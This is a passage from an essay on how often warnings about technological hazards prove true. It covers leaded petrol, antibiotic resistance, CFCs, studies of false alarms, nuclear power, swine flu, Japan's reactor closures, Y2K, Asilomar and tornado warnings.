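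In May 1925, the Surgeon General met with the companies and health experts in Washington to discuss leaded petrol. Company representatives blamed the deaths on careless workers and stressed that nobody had shown any harm to the public. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, said that even if a company could control conditions inside a factory, nobody could control them across a whole country.

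The meeting ended after less than seven hours. The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months to study 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers, and it found "no good grounds" for a ban. But it warned that wider use or longer exposure might still be harmful, and it urged the Public Health Service to ask Congress to fund long-term studies.

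That was a defensible judgement. Seven months is too short to detect a disease that may take years to develop, and the scientists admitted this. The neglect came afterwards, when the Public Health Service never carried out the research. For the next 40 years, General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation paid for every study of the additive.

Robert Kehoe, the industry's main researcher, compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and could not be very harmful. When critics objected that everyone at the plant had breathed the fumes, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that Kehoe's comparison groups were also contaminated. He and his colleagues measured lead in Greenland ice and ancient mummies, and found that people now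 carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

In 1973, US regulators ordered the first reductions in the lead content of petrol. By then General Motors had its own reason to give up lead, which ruins the catalytic converters the company was about to install to meet new pollution rules. The United States completed its phase-out in 1995, and nearly all other countries had followed by 2012. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021.

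The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000. Researchers associate the decline with an average gain of 5 to 6 IQ points, worth $100 billion to $300 billion for each year's births, according to one estimate. Removing lead from petrol doesn't account for the whole decline, because manufacturers also removed it from food cans and house paint in the same period.

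A loss of 5 IQ points is hard to notice in one child, and the industry had dismissed it as small. But if IQ scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering the mean to 95 doubles the share of people with severe difficulties (scores below 70), from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent. The share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent.

Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the agency's chapter, was not a neutral historian. He had published the 1979 study that linked lead in children's teeth to lower IQ, and the industry had responded by attacking his character. Readers may want to discount his view of the companies, but the committee's request for more research does not depend on it.

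### Antibiotic resistance

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance to the drug in his Nobel lecture in December 1945. In the laboratory, bacteria easily became resistant when they were exposed to doses too small to kill them. Fleming feared that people would one day buy penicillin in shops, take too little, and breed resistant bacteria in their own bodies. He imagined a man who treats a sore throat this way and then infects his wife, who dies because the drug no longer works.

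Fleming's warning was more speculative than Hamilton's about lead, because he was predicting an epidemic from what he had seen in a dish. But by 1948, doctors at a London hospital were finding resistance to penicillin in more than half of the staphylococcus infections they tested.

Britain acted on part of Fleming's warning in 1947, when it restricted penicillin to people with a prescription. This addressed self-medication, but not doctors who prescribe antibiotics too freely. Fleming's lecture also left out farming. From the 1950s, many farmers fed low doses of antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster, which is the sort of exposure that breeds resistance.

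In Britain, the Swann Committee, an expert group, examined the use of antibiotics as growth promoters and recommended restrictions in 1969. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that the committee's conclusions were later weakened on the basis of what scientists knew precisely, with little regard for what they did not know. Nobody properly followed up the committee's concerns about resistance until the 1990s. The European Union finished banning the practice in 2006.

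Overconfidence was more understandable with antibiotics than with asbestos. For several decades, drug companies kept producing new antibiotics, so when one stopped working, doctors could usually switch to another. The supply of new drugs later slowed, but bacteria continued to develop resistance to the old ones.

Researchers with the Global Burden of Disease project estimated in 2024 that resistant bacteria had directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and contributed to 4.71 million. Some of that resistance would have evolved even if everyone had used antibiotics sensibly, so the harm from ignoring Fleming is only the deaths that more careful use would have prevented. We can't measure those deaths directly because we can't observe what would have happened without the misuse, and scientists still dispute how much resistance comes from farms. Antibiotics have also saved an enormous number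 of lives.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, also developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. They do not burn and are not toxic in ordinary use, so they were safer than the gases they replaced in refrigerators. Manufacturers later put them in aerosol cans.

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. People first worried about other threats to it. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* dates fears about supersonic airliners such as Concorde to 1970 and 1971. According to IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), the chemist Paul Crutzen and others warned at about the same time that nitrogen from human activities could reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone.

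In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about CFCs in *Nature*. Because almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they reasoned, the gases must drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms, which would react with ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Chemists could study these reactions in the laboratory, and scientists had already detected CFCs in the air. But nobody had observed any loss of ozone caused by CFCs. *Twelve late lessons* states that before 1974 nobody had recognised even the possibility.

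Manufacturers replied that the theory was unproven. DuPont, the largest of them, promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. Some of their customers acted sooner, and Gee mentions a consumer goods company that had dropped CFC aerosols by 1977. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and a year later the European Community adopted a voluntary agreement to limit production. Companies could replace CFCs fairly easily as propellants but less easily in refrigeration, where their use continued.

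Concern then faded for a while, partly because the forecasts became less severe. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2 to 4 per cent. In May 1985, Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling dramatically every spring. None of the models had predicted this. Chlorine turned out to be the cause, through reactions on icy clouds that Molina and Rowland had not considered.

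In March 1985, governments signed a general treaty in Vienna to protect the ozone layer, two months before the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica was published. In September 1987, they agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. The Open University notes that they did so before anyone had evidence linking the hole to CFCs, and without definite examples of damage to people or ecosystems. It adds that the discovery of the hole helped spur governments to act, though some negotiators say it made little difference. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and governments later tightened the protocol into a complete phase-out.

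Whether the response to ozone depletion was quick depends on the comparison. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* calls it an "immediate global response" in its subtitle. Mégie (2006) stresses that the issue emerged in the early 1970s but international rules to limit the worst effects came only in the mid-1980s. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, thought the world had escaped "by good fortune rather than good judgement", with nobody dead or harmed. This was too optimistic, since in 2001 the European Environment Agency expected some thousands of extra skin cancers over the next 50 years.

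Farman was right that luck played a part. Crutzen later pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He argued that if the industry had happened to build its products around bromine, there could have been an ozone hole over the whole planet in the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

In 2009, a team led by Paul Newman of NASA modelled a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which production of CFCs and similar gases grew by 3 per cent a year. This world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and about two thirds by 2065. The dose of sunburn-causing radiation in a northern summer more than doubled.

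The model probably overestimates what the protocol achieved, because in it nobody ever reacts as the ozone layer disappears. More realistically, governments would have acted some years later, after more damage. But even a short delay would have done lasting harm, because the most common CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years.

### Were the speculative warnings the ones people ignored?

The table shows how long it took before anyone acted on each warning. The first lasting rule listed is British for asbestos and antibiotics, and American for leaded petrol and CFCs.

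| Hazard | First warning | Evidence at the time | First lasting rule | Broader action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | Injured workers | 1931, dust controls (33 years) | 1999, British ban (101 years) |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | Lead poisoning from other sources | 1973, limits on lead content (51 years) | 1995, end of US phase-out (73 years) |
| Antibiotic resistance | 1945 | Resistance in the laboratory | 1947, prescriptions (2 years) | 2006, EU ban on growth promoters (61 years) |
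| CFCs | 1974 | Theory and laboratory chemistry | 1978, aerosol ban (4 years) | 1987, Montreal Protocol (13 years) |

The delays in the table get shorter from top to bottom, as the warnings become more speculative. Asbestos, where the evidence was most direct, had the longest delay, while the purely theoretical warning about CFCs led to an international treaty within 13 years. One would expect the opposite if people neglected warnings mainly because they seemed speculative.

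Four cases are too few to show that speculative warnings do better, and the dates suggest another explanation. The American limits on lead and the aerosol ban came five years apart, although the first warnings were half a century apart. In the 1970s, the United States had a new Environmental Protection Agency, and public concern about pollution was high. CFCs also had few producers, and there were substitutes for many uses. The table does show that stronger evidence was not enough to bring quick action.

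The most damaging cases are also poor evidence for worrying about purely hypothetical harms. Asbestos had already injured workers when Deane wrote her report. Lead additives had killed at least 11 people before the 1925 conference, and doctors were treating resistant infections within three years of Fleming's lecture. In each case, people could have avoided much of the later harm by following up on what they could already see. A government could learn this lesson and still spend nothing on a danger such as mirror bacteria, which have not hurt anyone.

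CFCs are the strongest case for attending to a harm that nobody has observed. When Farman reported the ozone hole in 1985, scientists had already studied ozone and chlorine for 11 years, so they had a likely explanation and knew what to measure. Diplomats had a treaty to build on, and the aerosol ban had already reduced emissions. If everyone had dismissed Molina and Rowland in 1974, the search for the cause would have begun only after Farman's report.

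But Molina and Rowland's warning was easier to check than many speculative warnings. It concerned a substance already in the air and a reaction that chemists could test, and researchers could look for the damage with existing instruments. The case supports studying a theoretical risk when study can confirm or refute it, but it offers less support for worrying about a machine that nobody knows how to build.

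### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The cases in the two *Late lessons* volumes cannot establish that people should nearly always heed early warnings, because the first volume was limited to warnings that had come true.

We can't tell from the 14 cases in the 2001 volume how often such warnings are right, because the book would contain the same 14 chapters however many false warnings people had issued. Suppose that people issued 20 warnings in the twentieth century with about as much evidence behind them, including these 14. Then at least 70 per cent were right, and a sensible government would act on most such warnings. But if people issued 1,400 and only these 14 were right, 99 per cent were wrong.

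The editors knew that all their cases were missed warnings, and they looked for cases of needless precaution to include. They asked industry representatives for examples. The representatives pointed them to an American publication with about 25, but did not accept an invitation to write up the strongest half dozen. The 2013 volume includes a separate study of alleged false alarms.

In his review of the European Environment Agency's first volume, R. L. Maynard found it "very odd" that the volume identified no needless precautions. He asked how anyone could tell that a precaution had been unnecessary. If a company abandons a promising drug because of a worrying laboratory test, for example, nobody will ever learn whether the drug was safe. He concluded that the volume clearly presented regulators as often getting things wrong, but "we have no way of knowing how often they 'get things right'".

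The fear that supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer illustrates this difficulty. Only a handful of Concordes entered service, mostly for commercial reasons, so nobody found out what a large fleet would have done. Because the warning was neither missed nor proven false, it is easy to leave out of a history.

Hindsight also makes past warnings look clearer than they were. When Deane reported on asbestos, it was one of four dusty trades she discussed that year, and her readers could not know which would go on to kill hundreds of thousands of people. A historian who works backwards from the deaths will almost always find somebody who foresaw them. This does little to excuse the neglect of Deane's warning, because she reported actual injuries and a modest survey of workers would have been feasible at the time.

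The editors' choice of cases also weakens one of their general conclusions. In the 2013 volume, the European Environment Agency observes that most of the hazards it studied proved more diverse and widespread than people had first thought. Asbestos, for example, was linked first to lung scarring, then to lung cancer, and then to mesothelioma. The agency says people should consider this pattern when judging new risks. But hazards that turned out milder than expected were unlikely to get into a book about neglected warnings, so the pattern may be much less common among hazards in general.

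These histories can still show how a warning comes to be neglected, and asbestos and leaded petrol show that the harm can be enormous. But a government also needs to know how often warnings are right. To find out, it would have to start from a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out.

### Inattention and obstruction

Some harms came without warning, so paying more attention to warnings would not have helped. For example, doctors once prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women, and *Twelve late lessons* describes its effects on their children as a complete surprise.

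In other cases, a warning existed but hardly anyone with the power to act paid attention. This best describes asbestos before 1930. Reports by Deane and her colleagues appeared in an official publication that circulated widely among politicians, but nobody collected the death statistics she had said would be useful. Similarly, British officials cited the absence of evidence that cows passed BSE to their calves, but research to check this did not begin until 1989, three years after vets had identified the disease. The research eventually showed that cows could pass it on.

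Inattention is a much weaker explanation for the later delays over asbestos. By 1965, governments knew that it caused cancer, and newspapers and television covered it regularly for the next decade, but Britain did not ban it until 1999. *Twelve late lessons* lists asbestos among several cases in which decision-makers effectively ignored even "loud and late" warnings for short-term economic and political reasons. In his preface to the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency's director, Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, wrote that a lack of political will seemed to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

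The histories can show only so much about dismissal, because if an industry has the influence to block a rule, persuading more people to take the risk seriously may not get it passed. Public pressure did sometimes help. In 1982, a British television documentary about a woman dying of mesothelioma led the government to adopt controls that an official inquiry had recommended three years earlier.

Leaded petrol went through both stages, but in the opposite order to asbestos. The danger drew intense public attention in 1924 and 1925, when workers' deaths made headlines, New York imposed a ban and a national conference met. The companies won the argument, and public interest then collapsed for about 35 years. A ban in 1925 would have been controversial, because the evidence of harm to the public was still weak. But the long-term studies the committee requested would not have required anyone to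 give up leaded petrol, and they might have supplied that evidence decades before Patterson and Needleman did.

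## How often do warnings about technology turn out to be false, and what do false alarms cost?

Edward Lawless's 1977 book about technologies that had alarmed the American public contains the closest thing to a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. The sociologist Allan Mazur later looked up what scientists had concluded about 31 of Lawless's cases after 30 to 50 years. Those warnings dated from 1948 to 1971 and included ones about DDT, fluoridated water, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills.

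### Mazur's 31 controversies

According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the 31 warnings were valid and 13 (42 per cent) were false alarms. That figure is rough, because even a random sample of 31 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26 and 59 per cent. Lawless's sample was not random. He picked his cases from more than 200 episodes without following strict criteria, and all of them had already made the news, so the list leaves out worries that a laboratory checked and quietly dropped.

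Mazur also looked for signs that people could have used at the time to judge which warnings were true. The best sign was the source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared on its own than if the news was already full of other health threats. The amount of coverage was not a useful sign, since warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were true about as often as those that received routine treatment.

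These signs only change the odds that a warning is true. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* had neither. She wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers remembered two recent scares, a true one about the drug thalidomide and a false one about weedkiller on cranberries. Mazur also derived the signs from the same 31 cases they are meant to explain, so they may work less well on new warnings. They do fit the CFC warning, which came after the period he studied, because Molina and Rowland were university chemists who published in a leading journal.

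### The 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner report a much lower figure in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk, such as with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the activity did not pose that risk. A decision to study the risk further did not count as acting against it.

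To find cases, they searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from a handful of books. They then compared each allegation with reviews by international scientific bodies or, if there were none, with national reviews and journal articles. Their verdicts add up as follows.

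| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, ozone loss, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes and cancer |
| The dispute was about trading one risk for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
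| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight |

The sweetener saccharin, the simplest of the four cases, caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats appears to be irrelevant to people. Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects, but American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They remained reluctant to approve the technique for years, although a World Health Organization review found in 1981 that irradiated food was safe to eat.

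The other two were forecasts about natural diseases. In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the harvest for a second year. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. In 1976, the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

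### Why 4 in 88 is not a false-alarm rate

The 88 cases are warnings that critics of regulation had called false alarms, and only 4 met a strict definition of one. Some of the critics used the label very broadly, applying it even to global warming and the ozone hole. The list also leaves out false alarms that no critic wrote about and most of the true warnings that nobody disputes, so the result does not show that fewer than 5 per cent of all warnings are false.

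The definition also leaves out every scare that regulators ignored, even baseless ones, and it requires strong evidence to declare something harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Cases that scientists cannot settle go into the undecided group, which was the largest.

Some of those cases have since become clearer. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. But the undecided group also includes BSE, which the European Environment Agency's own first volume treats as a missed warning. Reclassifying the undecided cases would therefore add to both the false alarms and the real risks.

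The study set a lower bar for calling a risk real, according to the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Cox (2007) objects that it counted risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance because a company had contaminated its own product or because regulators had assumed that children swallow polluted soil. Such criteria could count a nonexistent risk as real. The verdict on acid rain depends heavily on how the claim is worded. Hansen and Tickner call the risk real because acid rain had damaged some high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, but the government assessment that reported this damage also found that most American forests were not known to be affected. Both findings are consistent with the view that people had exaggerated the danger.

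### How both studies can be right

Mazur asked how many public warnings turned out to be wrong, while Hansen and Tickner counted only alleged overreactions that involved both a needless rule and strong evidence that it was needless. Their criteria exclude most false warnings, which either never lead to a rule or are never followed by strong evidence of safety.

Removing some of these filters brings the two results closer. Without the undecided cases and the two groups that involve disputes about definitions and trade-offs, 32 cases remain, of which 4, or about 13 per cent, were false. If we then add the 11 unregulated alarms and assume all were baseless, the share rises to 15 out of 43, or 35 per cent, not far from Mazur's 42 per cent. That is an upper limit, because the unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

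The two studies disagree about some facts. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur for eight of their alleged false alarms, but they accept only one of these, the corn blight, as a false alarm. They class two others, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as real risks.

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), the version that Cox criticised, concludes that worry about false positives is not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle in future. This goes further than its evidence allows. The paper itself suggests that regulators made few needless rules because cost-benefit analysis, court challenges and slow procedures helped prevent them. If regulators acted on weaker evidence, as the principle recommends, they would act on more of the warnings that Mazur found to be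 false. We therefore cannot use the low number of mistakes under cautious rule-making to predict how many there would be under a less demanding standard.

### Was nuclear power a false alarm?

Critics consider fear of nuclear power the most harmful overreaction to a technology. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American companies stopped ordering new reactors for decades. The critics say this fear left the country dependent on fossil fuels.

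Hansen and Tickner reject this for several reasons. Major accidents can happen, as Chernobyl and Fukushima proved. A 1975 government report had put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. With about 70 American reactors at the end of the 1970s, that meant one such accident every 4 to 360 years, so experts could hardly say that the public was miscalculating. The industry was also in financial trouble before Three Mile Island. By late 1975, companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. There was no formal ban, and nobody had agreed on what to do with the waste. Hansen and Tickner argue that critics who discuss only accidents and radiation leaks define the risk too narrowly.

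Hansen and Tickner are right that nuclear power does not meet their definition, because the danger existed, but that doesn't answer the critics' main complaint, that people overreacted to it. They begin their chapter by including the "over-regulation of minor risks" among false positives, then adopt a definition that covers only risks that later evidence shows to be absent. Under that definition, a rule that costs a hundred times more than the harm it prevents could never be a false positive if there was any harm at all.

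Their definition of the risk is also narrow, because it includes the cost of reactors and the waste but not the harm from the coal and gas that people burned instead. Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, calculate that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. The figure depends on assuming that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the electricity, but even a much smaller number would exceed any serious count of deaths from nuclear accidents. Nuclear power would fit better among the cases that trade one risk for another.

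The financial argument is also weaker than it looks, because regulation may have caused some of the expense. A book review of *Safe Enough?*, a history of American reactor safety, describes how early regulators and the industry misunderstood the technology's risks, which made the public distrustful, and "excessive and chaotic regulation" followed. If this account is right, early overconfidence helped to produce the later overreaction. The response to nuclear power could have been excessive even if the warnings were not false, so people who count false alarms should say whether they mean false warnings or excessive responses.

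### Swine flu in 1976

The swine flu programme is the best-documented case of what a false alarm cost. In early 1976, a new flu virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain, and according to a popular theory, epidemics came every 11 years and the next one was due. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country and asked Congress for $135 million.

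About 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme in December. The epidemic had not arrived, and doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) identified 532 people who developed it after vaccination. Some would have developed it anyway, so the paper attributes just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations to the vaccine, or roughly 400 in all. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* gives a reported total of 25 deaths among the cases, though the vaccine will have caused somewhat fewer, since some of those who died would have developed the syndrome without it.

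The financial costs are easier to add up. According to Hansen and Tickner, the federal government spent a little over $100 million on the programme and the states about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and compensation and legal costs probably added another $100 million, for a total of about $225 million. By comparison, the flu epidemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion.

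Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defended the decision 30 years later, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. David Sencer had an interest in saying so, since he had recommended the programme as director of the Center for Disease Control and lost his job over it. But his argument has some support. Even with the lawsuits, the programme cost about 6 per cent of what the 1968 epidemic did, so a modest chance of a similar epidemic could have justified it.

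It is harder to say whether officials needed to inject anyone so early. One member of the expert committee had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Manufacturing would have cost nearly as much, but the vaccine could not have caused Guillain-Barré syndrome unless the virus returned and people were injected. The committee barely discussed the idea. Sencer and others feared that a stored vaccine would reach people too late, and the programme's speed suggests that this fear was reasonable. Sencer and Millar report that it vaccinated 45 million people in 10 weeks, and at that rate it would have needed about 44 weeks to reach all 200 million Americans. Officials could have compromised, for example by vaccinating the elderly first and storing the rest of the vaccine. They also had evidence that the virus was less dangerous than they feared. British researchers had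 given it to six volunteers, of whom four developed minor symptoms and two developed none.

The programme did some good. The government set up a national system for tracking disease, and researchers learned a great deal about flu vaccines and Guillain-Barré syndrome.

### Scares without rules

False alarms can do damage even when regulators refuse to act on them. In 1998, a small study in *The Lancet* suggested that the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, might be linked to autism. Large studies found no connection, and health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner therefore class the case as an unregulated alarm and play down its effects, noting that British vaccination rates were recovering. But many children who had missed their injections never caught up. In 2012 and 2013, measles infected more than 1,000 people in and around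 Swansea in Wales, and one man died.

A scare can produce the symptoms it warns about. *Health Scares* (MacKrill, Witthöft and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people watched a television documentary about the supposed dangers of Wi-Fi, then sat through a fake exposure to a Wi-Fi signal that they thought was real. Highly anxious viewers were more likely to report symptoms after seeing the film. Any count that starts with regulations misses costs like these.

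### Japan's reactors after 2011

Japan's closure of its nuclear reactors is the best-studied example of how many people a precaution can kill, although it followed a real accident, at Fukushima, rather than a false alarm. Nuclear power had supplied about 30 per cent of Japan's electricity. The government first closed the reactors in places with a high risk of earthquakes, then the others as public concern grew, and by May 2012 all of them were off the grid.

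To avoid blackouts, the government asked people to use less electricity, especially by setting air conditioners to 28°C or using fans instead. It set each region a target for cutting summer use, from zero in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, to 15 per cent around Tokyo. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, used these differences to estimate the effect on health. Hot days became deadlier in regions with higher targets, and the campaigns may have led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year. The targets depended mostly on how much nuclear power a region had used before, not on its residents' health, which makes it more likely that the campaigns caused the deaths.

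Electricity also became more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimate that the higher prices killed more people in four years than the accident did, if their results hold for the whole country. They put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. He and Tanaka's figure for a single year is more than five times that total, but the two studies measure different things. Neidell and his co-authors looked only at prices and found extra deaths in winter, when people economised on heating. He and Tanaka found that price rises explained just 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use.

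These numbers don't prove that Japan should have kept every reactor running. Neither estimate subtracts the harm from accidents that the closures may have prevented, and regulators had overlooked other weak points besides the sea wall at Fukushima. Many of the deaths also resulted from how the government handled the shortage. It could have told elderly people to keep their air conditioning on during heatwaves, asked factories to save more, and reopened the reactors in low-risk areas sooner. *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany* (2019) adds that both countries could have avoided many deaths by cutting coal and gas instead of nuclear power.

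### The Year 2000 repairs

People sometimes disagree about whether a warning was false even after the predicted date has passed. Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so computers might mistake the year 2000 for 1900. This fault was never speculative, and in the late 1990s some shops' tills were already failing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Some people also predicted that banks, power grids and hospitals would all break down on the same night, which was speculative because nobody had observed such a disaster.

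Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide on repairs for the Y2K bug, about $100 billion of it in the United States. Very little then went wrong. The US military lost some of its satellite intelligence for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

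A special committee of the US Senate concluded from the quiet new year that the Y2K repairs had worked, and titled its final report "Crisis Averted". The Australian economist John Quiggin thought much of the money was wasted. He pointed out that countries that had started late and spent little, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few serious problems, as did the many small firms that had done nothing.

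Comparing people who made the repairs with people who did not gives better evidence than the quiet new year alone, but the comparison is imperfect. Countries that spent less on repairs often relied less on old computer systems, and they could install software that American companies had already corrected. Waiting for a failure is also more acceptable for a small firm's payroll program, which can be fixed the next morning, than for a nuclear power station. Repairs to essential systems were probably worth making in advance, and a good deal of the other work could probably have waited. It is hard to tell how much, because few organisations recorded which of the faults their engineers corrected would have stopped an important service.

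### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer. The risk was speculative, since nobody had seen such harm. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and other leading scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to stop certain kinds of experiments until they understood the dangers better.

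In February 1975, about 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to lift the moratorium for most experiments, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. The riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and they ruled out a few experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded.

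The scientists then tested the danger. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. Other work showed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut. From 1978, the National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules step by step.

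The strictest rules for ordinary recombinant DNA experiments would probably count as a regulatory false positive under Hansen and Tickner's definition, although their 88 cases do not include this research. The rules delayed some research by months or a few years but did not stop the technology. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to work at Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because American rules required the highest level of containment. The attempt failed, but a rival group succeeded the same year with an artificial copy of the gene, which faced lighter restrictions. The resulting insulin went on sale in 1982.

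Opinions on Asilomar still differ. Berg continued to defend it, arguing that scientists had won the public's trust by raising the problem themselves. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, soon came to think the fears were groundless and the regulations a waste of time. Other critics think the meeting was not cautious enough, because the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda.

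Watson's objection relies partly on hindsight, since the experiments that showed the work to be safe came after the meeting. The rules were also designed to be temporary, which limited the harm if they proved unnecessary. The saccharin label, by comparison, stayed on American products until 2000. Hansen and Tickner write that over-regulation "can be quickly caught", but that depends on whether somebody has a duty to review the rule.

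### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

A false alarm may also make people less attentive to the next warning. Tornado warnings are a good test of this "cry wolf" effect because American forecasters issue many of them, and the share that are false alarms, about three quarters by some estimates, varies from place to place.

The economists Simmons and Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, after allowing for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. If a group of tornadoes would otherwise have killed 50 people, this increase would mean roughly 6 to 15 more deaths.

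This is a large effect, but casualties are only indirect evidence of what people did when they heard the sirens. In surveys, the actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms predicts how residents respond to a warning but not their estimates of that share, so people may be learning from experience without tracking how often warnings are false.

Forecasters cannot solve the problem just by issuing fewer warnings, because they would then miss more tornadoes or give people less time to take shelter. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons said reducing false alarms had merit. But he and Sutter had found that false alarms and the length of notice mattered about equally, so the National Weather Service could not expect to save lives by improving one at the expense of the other. It would have to make better forecasts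 or, as it plans to do, tell people how likely a tornado is instead of issuing an all-or-nothing warning.

False alarms about hurricanes seem to have less effect on how people respond to later warnings. In 1996, officials in South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast before Hurricane Bertha, which then came ashore further north. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast two months later. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked residents about Fran and found that the earlier false alarm had made little difference to whether people left. Residents can follow a hurricane on television for days and see why the forecast changed. This fits with research on other emergencies. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) concludes that people's response depends on what a warning tells them and how it reaches them.

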